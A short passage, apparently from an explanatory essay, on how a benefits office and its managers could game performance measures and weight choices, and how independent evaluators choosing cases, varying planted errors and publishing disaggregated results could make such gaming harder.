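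The benefits office could game its measures in similar ways under either goal. If it rewarded managers for keeping appeals low, they could send letters that nobody understood. If it rewarded them for successful appeals, they could let the office make more mistakes to begin with. Staff could learn to spot planted errors but miss real ones. Under RoF, a manager might choose weights that favoured whatever the agent already did well, which is why Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help set the weights.

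Outside evaluators would make these tricks harder. They could choose the cases, vary the planted errors and interview people the office had turned away. They should also publish results separately for each group and measure, since a single score would let the office offset a failed stop drill with high claimant satisfaction.
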